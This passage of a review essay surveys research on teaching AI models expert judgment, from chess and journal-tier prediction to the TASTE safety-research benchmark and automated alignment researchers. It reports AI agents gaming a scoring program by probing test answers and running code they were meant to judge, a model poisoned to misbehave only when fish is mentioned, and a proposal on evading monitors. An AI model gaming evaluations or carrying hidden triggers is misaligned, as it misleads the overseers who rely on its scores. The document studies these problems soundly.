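The method depends on players making different mistakes. If Ada and Ben make the same mistake in the third position, that mistake is the model's most probable move there. Adding more players like them doesn't help. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a proof that when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, a majority vote becomes certain to choose the wrong one as the number of votes grows.

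Shared mistakes are common in chess. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most probable move was a blunder when it imitated the weakest players and the best move when it imitated the strongest. The paper defines a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. In these positions, always choosing the most probable move when imitating the weakest players repeats their error.

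Maia-2 still had the knowledge it needed to play better. Jiao and colleagues trained simple programs to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity, and the programs were about 96% accurate at every skill level. The researchers then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns that activity into a move. For the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves on new positions of the same kind from 14.4% to 82.8%. A real beginner who overlooks a threat may not know to look for it, so the model can make the same mistake for a different reason.

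In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the conditions more directly with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest in their own way. A model trained on everything the experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

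Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do better than any one person if people write more about what they know, because correct answers then outnumber the misconceptions. In chess, a player who specialises in one opening reaches its positions more often and so contributes more of the moves recorded there. A model may also combine facts that no single expert knew all of. Simple voting can't do that, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their chess results to the removal of errors, not to new reasoning.

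### Better decisions, but nobody's in particular

A vote removes what is distinctive about each player, including the mistakes that identify them. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried to recognise their 400 amateurs from blunders alone, their success rate rose slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%. Omi and colleagues trained a model on the combined games of two players, and its style was close to the average of the two and matched neither player's.

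Imitating one person does not necessarily have this effect. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can outperform a single expert whose mistakes are random, by always choosing that expert's most probable answer. The model would keep the expert's consistent habits, good and bad, and remove only the random mistakes.

Many records of expert choices, such as journal acceptances, combine the decisions of many people. A model trained on the verdicts of hundreds of bridge engineers might judge the county's bridge better than any one of them, unless they all shared a mistake, such as treating every long crack as dangerous. But if the engineer, unlike the others, kept bridges open when a long crack had stopped growing, their verdicts would outweigh hers even if she were right.

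## Training on experts' recorded choices

Few experts leave as complete a record of their decisions as chess players do, but scientists leave several partial records. Journals accept or reject papers, researchers cite some papers far more than others, and scientists can say which of two proposals looks more worth pursuing. In 2026, several groups trained models on choices like these.

Recorded choices probably teach judgment better than prose does. In the earlier example of a bridge opinion, learning the engineer's phrasing reduced the model's loss far more than learning the verdict did. If a model is instead given a description of the bridge and trained to predict only "open" or "closed", imitating the engineer's phrasing does not reduce its loss.

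### Predicting where an idea was published

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models this way in eight fields. They first sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. In management, specialists on the team sorted 19 journals, placing *Academy of Management Journal* in the top tier and *Journal of Managerial Psychology* in the bottom one. In the other fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation figures and existing journal rankings. The team then gave every paper the tier of the journal that published it.

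A language model reduced each paper to a pitch of 120 to 150 words. The pitch covered the problem, the gap in earlier research, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution, but left out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch was for a study of whether job applicants who list video gaming on their CVs seem less employable than those who list a team sport. The models read each pitch and predicted its tier.

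The management models trained on 4,479 pitches, each labeled with one of four tiers. Each label carries at most two bits of information, so together they contain up to about 9,000 bits about how the field sorts ideas, compared with at most 150 in the engineer's verdicts.

The table shows the results in management on 120 new pitches, 30 from each tier. The human raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers.

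| Who or what chose the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best general model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Editors, individual average | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 26.7% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

Qwen3-4B is a very small model, and its training took about an hour on one chip, so its lead over the 11 general models can't come from greater overall ability. Those models were among the best available in March 2026, and newer ones have overtaken them. In the other fields, the best fine-tuned model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

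The editors' vote is a weaker benchmark than it sounds. Each pitch received only 3.2 ratings on average, and the 41.6% excludes 31 pitches with tied votes. The editors' agreement on the exact tier was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A journal's record combines many more decisions, so training on it may average out individual errors, as it did with the weaker chess players.

Much of the trained models' advantage came from placing the cutoffs between tiers where the field does. Six of the 11 general models never rated a pitch "limited", and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. A model that ranked every pitch perfectly but rated pitches too highly would still do badly on this test.

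Gong and colleagues also showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 chose the pitch from the higher tier 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Even models that did poorly at naming a pitch's tier could usually put two pitches in the right order. The editors, too, agreed much more on the order of the pitches (0.307) than on their exact tiers.

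### Confidence and written reasoning

A fine-tuned model gives each tier a probability, and the probability of its chosen tier serves as its confidence. When the researchers kept only the most confident tenth of each model's predictions, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. The editors' own confidence was almost useless as a guide to their accuracy, averaging 3.58 on a five-point scale when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Gong and colleagues suggest that journals could act quickly on the models' most confident predictions and save reviewers' time for the rest.

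That would work only if a journal used the probabilities to rank predictions and did not take them literally. In management, the probabilities from Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model, differed from its accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, presumably because they were far too high.

Training a model to reason in writing before choosing a tier produced worse results than training directly on the labels. The researchers used reinforcement learning, giving full reward for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one, provided the reasoning and the final answer agreed. The resulting model scored 40.3%, while the four management models trained on the labels scored 55.0% to 59.2%. GPT-5.5, with no special training, also did slightly worse across the eight fields when it reasoned at length (31.2%) than when it answered immediately (32.3%).

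The researchers' explanation resembles Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. If a field's standards are tacit, a model may learn them from examples but lose some when it has to argue in words.

The reward may also have hurt performance. A model with no idea of the right tier would average 0.40 by naming a middle tier but only 0.325 by naming the top or bottom one, so training encouraged cautious answers. The scoring also differed, because the reasoning model's score is an average over eight randomly sampled answers, whereas the other models always gave their most probable tier. In chess, that difference alone accounted for hundreds of rating points.

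### What a journal's tier measures

A paper's tier depends on its idea, but also on the quality of the study and the writing, the choice of reviewers, and where the authors submit it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the tier as a proxy for the field's evaluation, not as a measure of merit.

The tier also reflects a field's habits, which a model can learn without assessing any ideas. Some of the journal lists probably made this easy. The sociology list included tourism and hospitality journals, and the researchers defined the bottom tier to include journals that don't really belong to the field, so a pitch about hotels might reveal its tier through its subject. The psychology list included journals that mainly publish reviews of earlier research, such as *Psychological Bulletin*, and a pitch for a review reads differently from a pitch for an experiment. The researchers kept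 such journals in their main lists and excluded them only in additional checks.

Other results suggest that the models learned the standards of a particular field and period more than a general sense of what makes an idea good. The models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. One trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. The model trained on older papers labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional", which the researchers attribute to growing competition for space in the top journals. More competition doesn't make an idea worse, so that model had learned how selective the journals used to be.

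Shortening the pitches to 40–60 words lowered the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it must have been using the core idea to some extent. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it depended on the details or format of the longer pitches.

The comparison with editors has a more basic problem, because the editors and the model were doing different tasks. The survey asked the editors to rate "the quality of this research idea", not to guess which journal had published it. Each editor rated about eight pitches and had no labelled examples, while the model had trained on thousands. An editor who recognised a weak idea that a top journal had published would be marked wrong for rating it low. Editors also normally read a whole manuscript, including the results, rather than just a pitch.

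The experiment therefore shows that the model predicts journal tiers better than editors' quality ratings do, but not that it would make a better editor. To compare them fairly, researchers could let the editors study a few hundred labelled pitches first. They could also score both against a later outcome, such as whether other scientists repeated the findings.

The model copies an institution rather than any person in it, so it would also copy the institution's faults. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on publication records may inherit journals' documented preference for incremental work over novel work.

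### Training on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on citations instead of journals. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. The model read both papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing, and received a reward if it picked the more cited paper. In the test, it had to pick the same paper when the order was reversed.

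Their best model judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high without this training, at 81.6%. This fits the results from management, where general models were also much better at comparing two ideas than at naming a tier.

Written reasoning didn't prevent success here, so the poor result in management probably doesn't apply to judgments about research in general. But Tong and colleagues did not train a version that answered without reasoning, so their results can't show that the reasoning helped.

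Citations are a flawed measure of quality. Gong and colleagues object that they take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, none of which shows what a reviewer should have thought at the time. A paper can also attract citations because its topic is fashionable. In one published example, the model chose a paper on an optimisation method partly because such methods stay useful for longer than techniques for producing training data. That may be a sensible way to predict popularity, but it doesn't assess whether the method works.

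Training also made Tong and colleagues' model better at predicting which of two papers had received higher scores from reviewers at a machine-learning conference, raising its accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. Training still helped when both papers in a pair had links to the same faculty member, so the model wasn't relying only on signs of a famous author. It had apparently learned something that predicts both citations and reviewers' scores, though that could include fashion as well as merit.

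### Learning one researcher's preferences

Journal tiers and citations combine the choices of many people. Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to learn the preferences of one researcher at a time in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026). Seven researchers who study quantum algorithms each saw 25 pairs of research proposals and chose the one they preferred from each pair, much as experts do for AI safety proposals in the TASTE benchmark. The method learned from each person's first 15 choices and then predicted the other ten.

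A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony (how simple the method is for what it does), depth and algorithmic complexity (how well the proposal supports its claims of efficiency). These scores are the same for everyone. The method then calculates a preference *U* between proposals A and B:

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + the sum over all rules *r* of *α*ᵣ(*a*ᵣ(A) − *a*ᵣ(B))

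Each *x* is A's score minus B's score on one criterion, and each *w* is the weight the researcher gives that criterion. A rule covers something the weights can't express. *a*ᵣ(A) indicates whether rule *r* applies to proposal A, and *α*ᵣ is the rule's strength. The method predicts that the researcher will choose A if *U* is positive and B if *U* is negative.

In an invented example, Ines and Tom compare two proposals that differ on only three criteria.

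| Criterion | A | B | Difference (*x*) | Ines's weight | Tom's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Novelty | 3 | 1 | +2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Parsimony | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For Ines, *U* is −0.4 + 1.6 − 0.3 = +0.9, so she should choose A. For Tom, it is −1.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −1.0, so he should choose B. The difference comes from what matters to each of them, since they agree about what the proposals are like.

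Suppose Ines also distrusts any proposal that doesn't name an existing method for comparison. If this rule has a strength of −1.5 and applies only to A, her total falls to −0.6 and the prediction changes to B.

Fifteen choices are too few to estimate all this from scratch, so the method starts with weights and rules meant to represent researchers in general. It learned these from the verdicts of three language models that had access to the later outcome of the research behind each proposal. It then adjusts the weights to fit the individual's choices. It adds a personal rule only if the rule applies to at least five of the 15 comparisons, corrects at least one wrong prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong.

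Each score below is the share of held-out choices that a method predicted correctly whichever proposal came first, with more weight given to choices the researcher felt sure about.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model given the 15 choices in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| General weights and rules only | 0.680 |
| With personal weights | 0.679 |
| With personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

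The full method clearly beat prompting, but part of that advantage comes from the scoring. Swapping A and B always reverses the sign of *U*, so a formula with random weights would score about 0.5. A language model can choose whichever proposal comes first in both orders, which earns no credit.

The personal part of the method added only 0.013, or about one of the 70 held-out choices. Nearly all of the method's success came from the general weights and rules, which correspond to the item mean in the surveys.

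Fan and colleagues give a more encouraging example. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on five of their ten test pairs. The general version makes the same prediction for everyone, so it could not be right about both researchers on any of those five pairs. The full method was right about both on three of them. Across all ten pairs, it raised the number of correct predictions from four to eight for one researcher but lowered it from seven to six for the other. Those two changes alone would have raised the average accuracy for all seven researchers by about 0.04. The average rose by less, so personalisation probably made the predictions slightly worse overall for the other five.

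The researchers made all their choices in one sitting and didn't repeat any, so it isn't clear how much better a perfect copy could have done.

### The TIGER system

More data about each person might reveal more of their individual taste. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 research ideas each, from −2 to 2. (This is a different team from the one that tested models on 217 scientists' papers.) They trained a separate model on each person's ratings, and others on ratings by three AI models. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two ideas the person had rated higher, for requests it had not trained on.

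| Whose preferences | Trained on own ratings | Trained on the other person's | Trained on an AI model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

Even with 2,000 ratings, training on a person's own data beat training on the other person's by only two to five percentage points. The true advantage may be smaller, because the team also used the test requests to choose which version of each model to keep. The two researchers appear to belong to the same lab, so their tastes may be unusually similar.

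People's ratings were a much better guide to other people's judgments than AI models' ratings were. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review as input, but it suggests that a general model's opinion is a poor substitute for a colleague's.

TIGER then uses the predicted ratings to train a small model to propose ideas that the researcher will like. The small model could raise its score by making weak ideas sound impressive, so another model rewrites each idea in plain language before TIGER predicts its rating. This is meant to remove persuasive wording but keep the content, so that the reward depends on the idea itself.

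One researcher preferred TIGER's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would produce 36 or more wins out of 60 about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared ideas from their own version with ideas from the other's. The AI raters did, and they preferred their own version in all six pairings.

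General quality seems to have mattered more than personal taste. For one AI rater, Gu, Lin and colleagues compared the full system with versions that each lacked part of the reward. The full system won 51 of 76 comparisons against the version without the rater's predicted taste, and 69 of 76 against the version without checks on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The team has not yet carried out any of the proposed studies, so nobody knows whether the ideas the researchers preferred were better science.

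### Choices compared with prose

None of these studies compared a model trained on a group of experts' writing with one trained on the same experts' choices, but the indirect evidence favours training on choices. Fine-tuning on tiers more than doubled Qwen3-4B's score in management, whereas training on scientists' papers mostly made models copy more of the scientists' words and fewer of their ideas.

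Choices can also reveal influences that experts leave out of their writing, such as the sympathy that seems to have swayed the federal judges in the war crimes experiment. A model trained on the judges' votes could learn this influence if the case descriptions mentioned the defendant's remorse.

However, a record of choices alone doesn't include the reasons for them. The bridge engineer's verdicts fit both the length rule and the growth rule, and only her written reasons favour one of them, so verdicts and reasons are more useful together than either is alone. Reasons also let other people check a decision. If a model labels a pitch "limited" without giving an argument, an editor can examine only the model's past accuracy.

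Records of choices also cover only cases that somebody has already decided. Every pitch in the journal study came from a published paper, so the data included no idea that every journal had rejected. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers attract few citations at first, so a model trained on early counts would learn to rate them poorly.

A model's confidence is little assurance that it is right about an unfamiliar case. The most confident journal predictions were highly accurate, but they were tested on new papers from the kinds of journals the models had trained on. A model trained on the engineer's verdicts might be just as confident about the county's bridge, although she has never ruled on a long crack that had stopped growing. Her verdicts on a few such bridges would probably teach the model more than another hundred of her ordinary ones.

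## Judging and doing AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns systems that don't exist yet, or questions such as whether a model is lying, so it can be hard to measure whether a project has worked. Safety researchers therefore depend on each other's opinions about which projects deserve months of effort. Some want AI systems to take over part of this research, which would mean relying on a model's opinions too.

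*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how closely models' opinions match those of experienced safety researchers. Baig did the work on a research fellowship run by Anthropic, where Joren and Benton work.

### From 93 proposals to 92 pairs

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and wrote questions that could have led to it. The team discarded the weak questions and added some of its own, ending up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals for each question, and the team kept three per question, 135 in all. One proposal would measure whether a model is better at evading a monitoring system when it can watch the system operate, for example by noticing delays.

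Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each one from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. A 1 meant typical language model output, and a 5 meant a proposal comparable to a full-time safety researcher's. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes of reading and four minutes of discussion for each proposal.

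The two pairs did not talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's. The table covers proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
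| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about half the time, as expected by chance, and discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose clearly only among those who were confident after talking, and that result comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

Transcripts of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

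For the final benchmark, the team used a researcher's preference between two proposals only if the researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could answer different questions. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

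To estimate how well another researcher would do, the team randomly picked one score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not spoken to the first. The higher score went to the proposal the first researcher had rated higher 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs of proposals.

### The models' scores

Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. All the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models available at the time.

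With 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* pairs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 5.1 percentage points for a score of 60%. The 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It chose the researcher's proposal in about 55 pairs, compared with an average of 46 for guessing. If 19 models had opinions unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the best of them would still reach 60% about half the time.

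Fable 5's score is therefore weak evidence that it shares the researchers' judgment. Its improvement with extra reasoning is slightly better evidence. Its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both versions of the test. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more certain, although their score of 77% also has a margin of error of about nine points.

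Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may be close to the researchers on those pairs. If the 69% and the 60% come from the same runs, it agreed with the researcher on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but found that the models often did so anyway on these pairs, which likely explains their lower accuracy. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points on average. So part of the gap between models and researchers may come from models giving the question too much weight, which developers could probably correct.

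Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a researcher liked, then chose proposals that used those techniques. Favourite techniques are closer to a researcher's voice than to their judgment, since anyone could list them after reading a few of the researcher's comments.

Nobody appears to have published TASTE scores for newer models. A related test suggests that models are much better at assessing arguments than proposals. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of arguments about philosophy and AI risk with experts' ratings. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and other researchers also rated some of them. That comparison makes up 60% of their index, and the rest tests logical consistency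 and decision theory. Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, had the highest score, 73.6, where 0 is guessing and about 91 is the most they think a model could achieve. On a similar scale, Fable 5's TASTE score would be 20 and the researchers' would be 54. Arguments may be easier to judge because most of what a reader needs is on the page, whereas a proposal's value depends on how its experiments turn out.

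### Agreement and being right

TASTE measures agreement with only ten researchers, who came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and a research centre called Constellation. They may share opinions that other safety researchers would reject, and each answer marked correct is the preference of just one of them.

The team did not carry out the proposals, so none of these preferences has been checked against a result. Many of the disagreements were about facts, so at least one side must have been wrong. If a researcher liked a proposal because they expected its technique to work, a model that correctly expected it to fail would lose a point.

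Experts' ratings of untested ideas have misled people before. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which experts rated language models' research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas. The preferences in TASTE still have some value, since the researchers in the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately, usually agreed with them. But a score of 77% would show only that a model could replace one of these researchers, including when the researcher is wrong.

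### Completing safety papers

A published paper shows which experiments its authors thought they needed to support their main finding. In July 2026, another group tested whether models could predict those experiments. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to hide everything except the main finding in four recent safety papers. Seven models then proposed up to 64 further experiments for each paper. Opus 4.8 checked the proposals against the hidden experiments and counted a match only if both changed the same thing in the same way.

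The table shows the average number found by three of the models over four runs.

| Subject of the paper | Hidden | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values before fine-tuning | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Whether models notice that someone else wrote part of their answer | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Shaping a model's behaviour in its original training | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
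| Bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of paper mattered more than the choice of model. In the last paper, researchers trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. The model behaved well in standard tests but badly when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments applied this finding to inoculation prompting, a connection none of the models made. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so without the instruction.

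The models' own suggestions were often reasonable. One was to give a tester only the finished model and see whether they could discover that fish triggered it. But a good plan earned nothing if it differed from the published one, as with Gu and colleagues' scientists, so the test measures how predictable the authors were more than how well the models plan. The result still fits the broader finding of *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) that strong models' ideas are reasonable but cover a narrower range than people's.

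The group originally reported that Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had memorised the third paper, because both claimed to recognise it, and left them out of that paper's final column. A reader building a similar test pointed out that Haiku 4.5 was released two months before the paper appeared, and that Sonnet 4.6's training data ended even earlier. The group accepted that its dates were wrong and that the models had probably claimed to recognise a paper they had not been trained on.

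It then asked the models to name each paper's authors from the title. Three models named four of the fish paper's five authors, but those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject, so the models could have guessed. The reader suggested asking about the paper's contents instead, and thought none of the models had memorised any of the four papers. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The small number of papers and runs is a bigger problem, and different instructions might have led the models to better ideas.

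### When a model trains against a copy

Besides using a good copy of an expert's judgment to choose between proposals, developers could use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that another model learns to produce work the expert would approve of. The copy would need to be more reliable for this purpose, because training pushes the model toward whatever gets a high score, including any work the copy overrates.

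Suppose a copy of the bridge engineer scores repair plans from 0 to 100. For 99% of plans, it gives the same score she would, and those scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80. The other 1% of plans include an impressive-looking inspection schedule that would miss a growing crack. The engineer would give these plans 20, but the copy gives them 95.

By ordinary standards this is an excellent copy. Its scores are 0.75 points too high on average and have a correlation of 0.81 with hers. A comparison on 50 randomly chosen plans would find no disagreement about 60% of the time. But if the county generates *n* plans and uses the one the copy scores highest, a flawed plan will win if there is at least one among them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^*n*.

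| Plans generated | Chance of choosing a flawed plan | Average score from the copy | Average score from the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 10% | 78 | 71 |
| 100 | 63% | 89 | 42 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95 | 20 |

A little selection helps, because the copy is usually right about which plan is better. With more selection, the copy gives the chosen plan higher and higher scores while the engineer's scores for it fall, until the county almost always chooses a plan she would reject. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored highest before. The same copy now has to judge plans very different from those on which it looked reliable.

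The same pattern appeared in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, where Ye and Benton (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for safety experiments. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. They also trained a small Qwen model to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 18 points for the research plans and 39 for the stories, but required up to about 100,000 gradings.

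To save the expert's time, Ye and Benton used a copy of the small model to grade in the expert's place. Its scores were positively correlated with the expert's, so training improved the work at first, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall. Even at the best stopping point, training had achieved only 39% of the possible improvement for the plans (about seven points) and 8% for the stories (about three points).

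Their solution is to keep consulting the expert while they train against the proxy, using the expert to score a sample of the results. They stop training when the expert's scores start to fall, collect written feedback on the model's latest work, update the proxy and resume. The most successful version instead updated the proxy at fixed intervals, by fine-tuning it on the feedback.

| How the proxy used the expert's feedback | Improvement achieved: plans | Improvement achieved: stories |
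|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39% | 8% |
| Feedback in its prompt | About 35% | Up to 35% |
| Repeated fine-tuning | 100% | 80–100% |

With fine-tuning, research plans improved by the full amount using a tenth as many expert gradings. For the stories, the written comments were essential. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores became misleading within 200 steps of every update, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Reasons seem to help a copy stay reliable on new kinds of work, and the engineer's reasons might help in the same way when two rules fit all her verdicts.

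The method would be harder to use with a human expert. Even the version for research plans that needed less expert grading began with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 in each round. At ten minutes each, the time TASTE allowed for a proposal, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. A model's judgment may also be easier to copy than a person's. Nobody carried out the plans, so "100%" means only that the expert model was as satisfied with them as it would have been after direct training.

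### Automated researchers

Two other projects at Anthropic let AI agents run experiments and see the results. Both were about alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This problem is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. If the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model would be 80% accurate with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

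Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They shared code and findings, worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods and submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked. With that many attempts, some of their score could come from fitting the test.

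The agents had learned from human writing and knew about earlier methods, but they found better ones by trying ideas and keeping those that scored well, not by copying a particular researcher. Several of their successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so an agent that faithfully copied the researchers' judgment might never have tried them. Choosing specific ideas in advance also worked much worse than letting the agents decide as results came in, because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work in practice.

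The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. In the coding task, some ran the programs, which they were supposed to judge using the weak model's labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. A measured score can therefore fail in the same way as an imitated expert, but researchers can check it by testing the method on data the agents have never seen.

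In such checks, the best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another of the agents' methods failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader test, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, the agents could see their scores on several benchmarks but not on one that the researchers held back. The top method for every behaviour improved the score on the held-back benchmark, and the improvements carried over to larger models.

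For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and agents.

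They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own. But in April, agents had done much better when each began with a different broad direction, because otherwise they all settled on a few similar ideas. People may therefore have helped by making the search more varied, even if their specific ideas added little.

### Research without a score

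Trial and error on this scale doesn't explain everything the newest models can do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose experiments efficiently. Each model decided what to try on eight AI research problems, while a separate model wrote the code and ran the experiments. The models and 24 human experts had up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best expert on each task 2.3 times as fast, measured in chip time (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). A model that only tried ideas at random would be unlikely to do that.

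This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 can plan experiments well when it sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next. But Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and chose ones with quick, measurable results. Their test doesn't cover what researchers did in TASTE, which was to decide what is worth studying before seeing any results.

Kanke tested something closer to that choice. Six models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read seven recent papers on language models, proposed five experiments for each and ranked them. Other agents then carried out the experiments, and three AI models judged how valuable the results were. Of 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. The top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but the study could not show that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had written.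 Humans didn't judge the results, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with experts would be.

Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs taste if agents can try enough different ideas. It may not when an experiment takes an hour and a program can score it. But the proposals behind TASTE describe projects of about four months, and many safety questions have no score even at the end of a project. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers at AI research and development.

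AI agents could help test how reliable the opinions collected for TASTE are by carrying out both proposals in some of the 92 pairs. Researchers who didn't know which proposal had been preferred could then compare the results. This would check the original preferences against measured outcomes when the proposals have a measurable goal, but people would still have to judge the value of the rest.

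## Proposals to make AI safe by imitating trusted people

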